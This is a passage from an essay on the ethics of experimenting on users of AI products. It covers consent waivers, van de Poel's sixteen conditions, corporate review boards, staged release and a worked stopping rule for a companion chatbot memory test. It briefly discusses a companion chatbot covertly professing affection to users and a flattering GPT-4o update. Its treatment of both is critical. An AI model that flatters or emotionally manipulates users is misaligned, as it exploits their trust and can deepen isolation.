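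4. Will they deceive anyone or delay the explanation? Then they must consider whether people could be identified or harmed, and whether they can tell them later and let them withdraw their data.
5. Are any of the people vulnerable, or might the harm last? If so, the study needs extra protection, such as long-term follow-up or review by the platform.

Sen and colleagues also borrow the medical idea of a dose. They argue that researchers should limit how often and how intensely they expose people to falsehoods, just as doctors give volunteers no more of a germ than a study needs. The Zurich team could have limited the dose by rejecting every draft with an invented biography.

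The tree is more useful than the waiver criteria for planning, because it makes researchers look for other ways to ask before they give up on asking. It leaves open what they should do if the moderators refuse. If they could then apply to a committee for a waiver, the community's permission would mean little. A refusal should normally end the study in that community, though the researchers could look for a willing one elsewhere.

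### Two tests that a company might run

Most companies could legally run the two tests below without a waiver, but the criteria are still a good guide to whether they should. In the first, an app changes the heading of a help screen from "Support" to "Get help" for half of its users and counts how many find what they need. In the second, a companion chatbot starts telling half of its users that it loves them and missed them while they were away. The company doesn't tell them about the change, and measures how often they come back.

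| Criterion | New wording on a help screen | Undisclosed change in affection |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Pass | Fail: users who depend on the chatbot could become more isolated |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Probably pass | Fail: the company can ask inside the app |
| No unnecessary use of identifiable data | Pass: counting clicks is enough | Unclear: checking for harm means following individuals |
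| No adverse effect on rights and welfare | Pass | Fail: the chatbot works on users' feelings without their knowledge |
| Information afterwards | Pass: a line on a page of changes | Doubtful: the explanation may itself hurt |

The help screen doesn't easily meet the second criterion, because the company could ask every user for consent. But reading the request would take longer than using the help screen, and the people who answered wouldn't be typical users. A committee that required consent here would protect nobody. That would change if the new wording made it harder to find a suicide helpline or cancel a subscription.

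The company behind the companion could run a blind comparison on adults who had agreed to take part. It could defend its test without consent by saying that people behave differently when they know their chatbot's affection is an experiment, and they probably do. Asking for consent would make the results somewhat less realistic, as Kalla's comparison suggests, but the company could still learn which version left people lonelier.

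Debriefing would also help the companion's users much less than it helped participants in the conspiracy experiments. A second conversation can show someone that the evidence for a conspiracy was false. But a lonely man who has spent a month believing that his companion missed him may be humiliated to learn that it was randomly assigned to say so. The company would then have to choose between hurting him with the truth and leaving him deceived, and it should not start a test that is likely to end that way.

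## Choosing safeguards that can stand in for consent

A chatbot might give a driver bad advice about a medicine that causes drowsiness, and the driver might then hit a cyclist. Nobody can ask the cyclist for consent beforehand, but she still has an interest in staying unhurt, knowing about the danger, having some say over it, and getting compensation if she is hit. Other safeguards can protect these interests when consent is impossible. Van de Poel gives the fullest list, with sixteen conditions for introducing a technology whose effects nobody yet knows.

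### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

He began with the Nuremberg Code, the 2013 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, and the part of the Common Rule that governs when an ethics committee may approve a study. He labelled each article with one or more of the four principles that Beauchamp and Childress use in medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy, and justice. The few articles that did not fit concerned who must carry out a duty, so he added a label for responsibility. He then grouped similar articles and considered whether each group made sense outside medicine. If a group did not, he looked for the moral concern behind it and wrote a new condition to meet that concern.

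Seven conditions concern avoiding harm. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks and benefits (condition 1), much as the Nuremberg judges required. They should monitor the effects while protecting privacy (2), be able and willing to change or stop the experiment (3), and contain the risks as far as they reasonably can (4). They should scale up deliberately, to prevent large-scale harm and learn more (5), a condition that draws on Karl Popper's preference for piecemeal reform over revolution. They should also keep the technology flexible and avoid locking people into it (6), because of Collingridge's control dilemma. Finally, experiments should not undermine a society's resilience (7), a condition based on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's warning that trying to prevent every risk can leave a society less able to cope with surprises.

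Two conditions concern doing good. Medical committees weigh risks against benefits, but van de Poel thinks developers of a new technology don't know enough to do this. He asks only that it be reasonable to expect some benefit to society (8). This is a weak requirement, since nearly every company can name a benefit. A company that does have figures for the risks and benefits should have to weigh them. The medical codes also require qualified investigators. Because a social experiment may have no single investigator, van de Poel instead wants a clear division of responsibility for running, monitoring and stopping it (9).

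Respect for autonomy was the hardest principle to adapt. Martin and Schinzinger had tried to preserve informed consent by letting a group consent, after wide publicity, on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, each member still has a veto. If a majority is enough, the decision may be justified, but he doubts that it is still informed consent. He therefore replaces informed consent with four conditions: subjects are informed (10), democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment (11), and subjects can influence it (12) and withdraw from it (13).

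A majority could still sacrifice a few people for everyone else's benefit. The conditions on influence and withdrawal guard against this, as do three conditions of justice. Vulnerable people should either be left out of the experiment, be given extra protection or benefit particularly from it (14). Hazards and benefits should be fairly distributed (15). Harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated (16).

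These conditions offer the cyclist more than a consent rule could. They offer less to a chatbot's users, because they would allow a company to tell users about an experiment and let them leave without asking them to join. Van de Poel's reasons for giving up individual consent, such as the difficulty of identifying everyone affected, mostly do not apply to an app's adult users. A company that can ask its users for consent should do so, and should also meet the sixteen conditions.

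Van de Poel does not rank the conditions. He regards each as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, asks whether some conditions are essential and others can give way to progress. Without an answer, a company could meet the easy ones and make excuses for not meeting the rest, so someone else has to judge whether it has done enough.

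### Review boards inside companies

In *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, the law professor Ryan Calo (2013) suggested that each company doing large-scale research on consumers should appoint a small committee of employees, from fields such as law and engineering, to review it. The committee would follow published principles, quickly approving studies clearly meant to help customers and looking harder at others, such as a study of how long cinemagoers will sit through advertisements before demanding a refund. Calo thought academic review would not suit companies, which must move fast and protect trade secrets. As an incentive, regulators might give companies with good committees some legal protection.

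He conceded that companies could game the system. The members' jobs would depend on the company whose plans they were judging, and unless they had a veto, only its managers could stop a study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, praise an ethics programme that Microsoft's research division set up in 2013, because it considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. But many companies do not let outsiders see how their committees work or what they decide, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). Outsiders then cannot tell whether a board has ever rejected a proposal.

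One compromise is a board of employees and outsiders that publishes its decisions. The employees could approve a test themselves if the outsiders took too long. This should apply only to minimal-risk tests, or the company could get a dangerous one approved by choosing outsiders who are too busy to reply.

### Making funding depend on review

Under American rules, IRBs should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, so they can approve research that is safe for its subjects even if the resulting technology could harm many other people. Bernstein and colleagues created the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University to deal with those wider risks. Researchers seeking certain AI grants must describe the dangers their work poses to society and how they will reduce them, and at least two academics from different fields comment. The researchers receive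 no money until the process is complete, which gives the reviewers more leverage.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for further work on all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported them all. Some teams changed what they would build. When the panel asked one group whether its AI tutors would replace teachers, the group promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another group planned to detect stress at work, which oppressive employers could use for surveillance. It promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from leaving the protections out.

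Of the 23 lead researchers on small grants who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, but the survey shows only what researchers thought of the process, and some had applied partly because of the review. Nobody measured whether the review made the public safer. The panel also could not stop a project, because the funder kept the final decision.

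The programme has lasted, and by November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. Panels raised concerns about bias in 80% of the institute's projects and about deliberate misuse in 61%. An AI company could copy the method by giving a project no staff or computing power until reviewers were satisfied. It would work best if the reviewers, not the project's sponsors, decided when their concerns had been met.

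### Giving people a part in the research

Review boards decide what is good for people who are absent from the discussion, and Mary Gray, who works in academia and at a company's research centre, wants those people to take part. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust* (2024), she argues that researchers must respect the human rights of the people who supply data and of the groups whose behaviour an AI system models. She considers the Belmont principles a good start but too focused on individuals. She treats informed consent as the minimum and suggests that researchers might also plan projects with the people affected or share ownership of the results.

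She uses ASL Citizen, a collection of about 84,000 videos of American Sign Language, as her model. The signers gave informed consent and could withdraw their data at any time, and some of the researchers were signers themselves. The data can help make voice-activated technology accessible to people who sign.

This answers Hansson's complaint that consent only lets people accept or reject a finished proposal. It is easier to do for a project that a community wants than for a product whose maker profits from holding people's attention. Gray also gives participants no general power to stop a project. A company could consult a panel of users for months and then ignore it, so a panel needs an agreed power, such as delaying a release until an independent board has heard its objections.

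### The evidence on ethics review

Most AI papers that collect data from people do not report ethical review. In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. About 9% had collected original data from people. Of these, 25.8% reported independent ethical review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying the participants. The share reporting review was 53.6% at NeurIPS but only 9.9% at AAAI. Some researchers may have had approval and not mentioned it, but readers then cannot check that the safeguard was in place.

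Conference reviewers can also flag a paper as ethically worrying, usually after the researchers have finished most of the work. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed 446 flagged papers that were rejected by or withdrawn from a leading AI conference and later reappeared in public. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 17% had altered the methods or procedures that raised the concern. The count omits projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may understate the effect of flagging. But a rejected author can submit to another conference, where reviewers may not notice the problem. Nishi and colleagues recommend requiring authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence.

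Ethics committees have much more power, since they can forbid a study before it starts, but it is hard to tell whether they use this power well. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes an examination of 104 reviews by boards at ten large American medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Consent forms are easy to correct, and a board that spends its time on them may neglect the dangers that subjects are least able to judge.

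The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, tested the boards more directly. For *Human Subjects Research* (2009), its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a medical device, and sent a plan for testing the device to three real boards. One board approved the plan unanimously and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators had chosen boards with light paperwork, so the test can't tell us how often boards make such mistakes, but it shows that a company able to choose its reviewers can look for lenient ones.

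Government oversight of review boards is limited. The United States has about 2,300 boards, and the HHS office that oversees research protections told GAO that it aimed to do three or four routine inspections a year. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither this office nor the FDA had assessed how well boards protect people. Both agencies have since consulted experts on how to measure this, but HHS has adopted no new method. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working*, had pointed out that audits mostly examine a committee's structure and procedures, which cannot show whether research subjects are any safer.

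Committees may still be useful, even though the evidence for them is weak. Two of the three boards did not approve GAO's dangerous device, and some researchers may drop bad ideas because they expect a refusal. But a company should not treat a committee's approval as proof that a product is safe. Committees usually review a project only once, before it begins. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends several reviews for high-risk AI research, since some harms appear only later. If a company releases a product in steps, a board could review the results before each one.

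### Releasing in steps

AI companies argue that they can learn about some risks only by releasing their systems. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a system. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". He also argued that a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening".

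Van de Poel makes much the same argument for condition 5, and it is a good one. But "gradual" can mean releasing a series of slightly more capable systems, each to everybody, or giving one system to a few people before the rest. Altman's argument about giving society time mainly supports the first, which does little to limit how many people a faulty version hurts. The second limits this if the company waits long enough to learn something. Neither is a reason to start with people who have not volunteered.

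In a staged release, the company usually decides whether to stop. Its managers may want to launch on time, and they can find an innocent explanation for a bad result. Medical researchers reduce this risk by writing a stopping rule before a trial begins and having an independent committee watch the data. In December 2006 Pfizer followed such a committee's advice and ended a trial of the heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 patients. By then 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. The company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the drug, and its scientists might have been tempted to wait for more data.

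How well a staged release protects people depends on what its developers measure when deciding whether to stop it. The committee monitoring the torcetrapib trial could protect patients because it was counting deaths. OpenAI tried its flattering GPT-4o update on a small group first, but it relied on users' approval, which was the wrong measure.

### Outside evaluation and compensation

Outside evaluators can look for dangers that a company has missed or does not want to find. But Britain's AISI has no legal power to block the release of models it tests. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to criticise it. They are in a stronger position if the law makes the company wait for their answer, as the EU's AI Act does before some real-world tests. Evaluators also need supervision, since AISI's cybersecurity test put outsiders at risk.

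Compensation cannot stop a project, but it makes harm more expensive for whoever causes it. The Declaration of Helsinki requires researchers to ensure compensation and treatment for subjects they injure. The Common Rule doesn't require compensation, but in studies above minimal risk, researchers must tell subjects whether any is available. If none is, injured people must sue. The United States avoids many vaccine lawsuits through a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays for certain injuries without proof of negligence. AI companies could pay into a similar fund based on how many people use their products. It would help bystanders as well as users, though compensation is a poor substitute for preventing deaths.

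### A companion chatbot that remembers

Suppose a companion chatbot has 20 million users, and its maker wants to add long-term memory so it can bring up things people told it months ago. The company plans to turn memory on for a random 1% of users, or 200,000 people, and mention this only in a list of changes. Engineers will watch for technical faults and count how often users return. If the fault and return rates look good after two weeks, the company will turn memory on for everyone.

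| Van de Poel's condition | The company's plan | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn | Not met: it has run no smaller study | First try memory on a few hundred paid adult volunteers |
| 2. Monitoring that protects privacy | Not met: it counts visits, not harm | Count crises and survey loneliness; remove names before anyone reads a chat |
| 3. Able and willing to stop | Partly: it can turn memory off but has not said when it would | Write a stopping rule |
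| 4. Risks contained | Partly: few users, but the chatbot remembers everything | Store nothing about health or sex unless the user asks |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Partly: it goes from 1% straight to 100% | Go from 1% to 5%, 20% and then 100%, with a review before each step |
| 6. Flexible, no lock-in | Not met: users may come to depend on being remembered | Warn them that memory may end, and let them save what it holds |
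| 7. Resilience not undermined | Unclear: the chatbot may crowd out friends | Measure time spent with other people |
| 8. Benefits reasonably expected | Met: users repeat themselves less | None needed |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Not met: the product team does everything | Name who monitors, who decides and who can stop the test |
| 10. Subjects informed | Not met: few will see the list | Explain memory on one short screen |
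| 11. Democratic approval | Not met: nobody outside approves it | Submit the plan to a public body |
| 12. Subjects have influence | Not met | Let a panel of users delay the next step |
| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly: they can only close their accounts | Add a button that erases the memory but keeps the companion |
| 14. Vulnerable people protected | Not met: the 1% may include teenagers and people in crisis | Admit only adults with no recent crisis, and study others separately before they get memory |
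| 15. Fair hazards and benefits | Partly: testers get memory first, but the company keeps the profit | Charge testers nothing, and share the results with them |
| 16. Harm reversible or compensated | Partly: it can delete data but not undo dependence | Pay for treatment from a fund set up beforehand |

The company should also ask for consent, because it can. It could recruit 400,000 adults and give memory to a random half of them. That would still give memory to 1% of its users, and the other half of the volunteers would provide a fair comparison.

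For the stopping rule, suppose that in an ordinary week 5 users in every 10,000 have a first serious crisis, such as a conversation about planning suicide. Each group should then have about 100 cases a week. Chance alone makes the difference between the groups vary by roughly the square root of their combined total. An independent committee checks the running totals every week for eight weeks. It pauses recruitment if the memory group's total exceeds the other group's by at least twice that square root, and orders memory switched off if the excess reaches three times the square root.

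| End of week | Cases without memory | Pause if cases with memory reach | Switch off if they reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 131 | 148 |
| 4 | 400 | 459 | 490 |
| 8 | 800 | 883 | 925 |

The committee also pauses the test within a day if a clinician judges that memory probably contributed to even one death. If memory is harmless, the weekly checks will cause an unnecessary pause less than 20% of the time and an unnecessary switch-off about 1% of the time. These rates seem acceptable, since a false alarm causes only some delay.

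The rule could still miss a real danger. If memory caused 10% more crises, the committee would have only about an even chance of ordering a pause at its last check. Among all 20 million users, that increase would put 8,000 more people in crisis over eight weeks. At the 5% stage, with a million people in each group, the committee would almost certainly notice the increase. For rarer harms, finding no cases would prove little. By the rule of three, an injury that none of the 200,000 suffered could still affect 300 of the 20 million.

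Stopping may also hurt people. Someone whose chatbot suddenly forgets her may be as distraught as Replika's users were. Unless memory is putting people in immediate danger, the company should stop the chatbot from storing anything new and remove the old memories over a few weeks.

Compensation raises a different problem, because nobody can tell which crises memory caused. If the committee switches memory off at 925 cases against 800, memory has probably caused about 125 of the 925. Offering treatment to all 925 people would be fairer than making each person prove that memory was to blame, which most could not do. At $1,000 each, this would cost less than $5 for every user who had received memory.

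The company cannot meet condition 11 on its own. The chatbot will store what the volunteers say about former partners, colleagues and children, none of whom have consented. The AI Act's testing rules do not cover companion chatbots, and no American agency has to approve the test. The company could publish its plan and invite objections, but the people the volunteers talk about will have no way to stop the test until a legislature gives a public body the power to refuse it.
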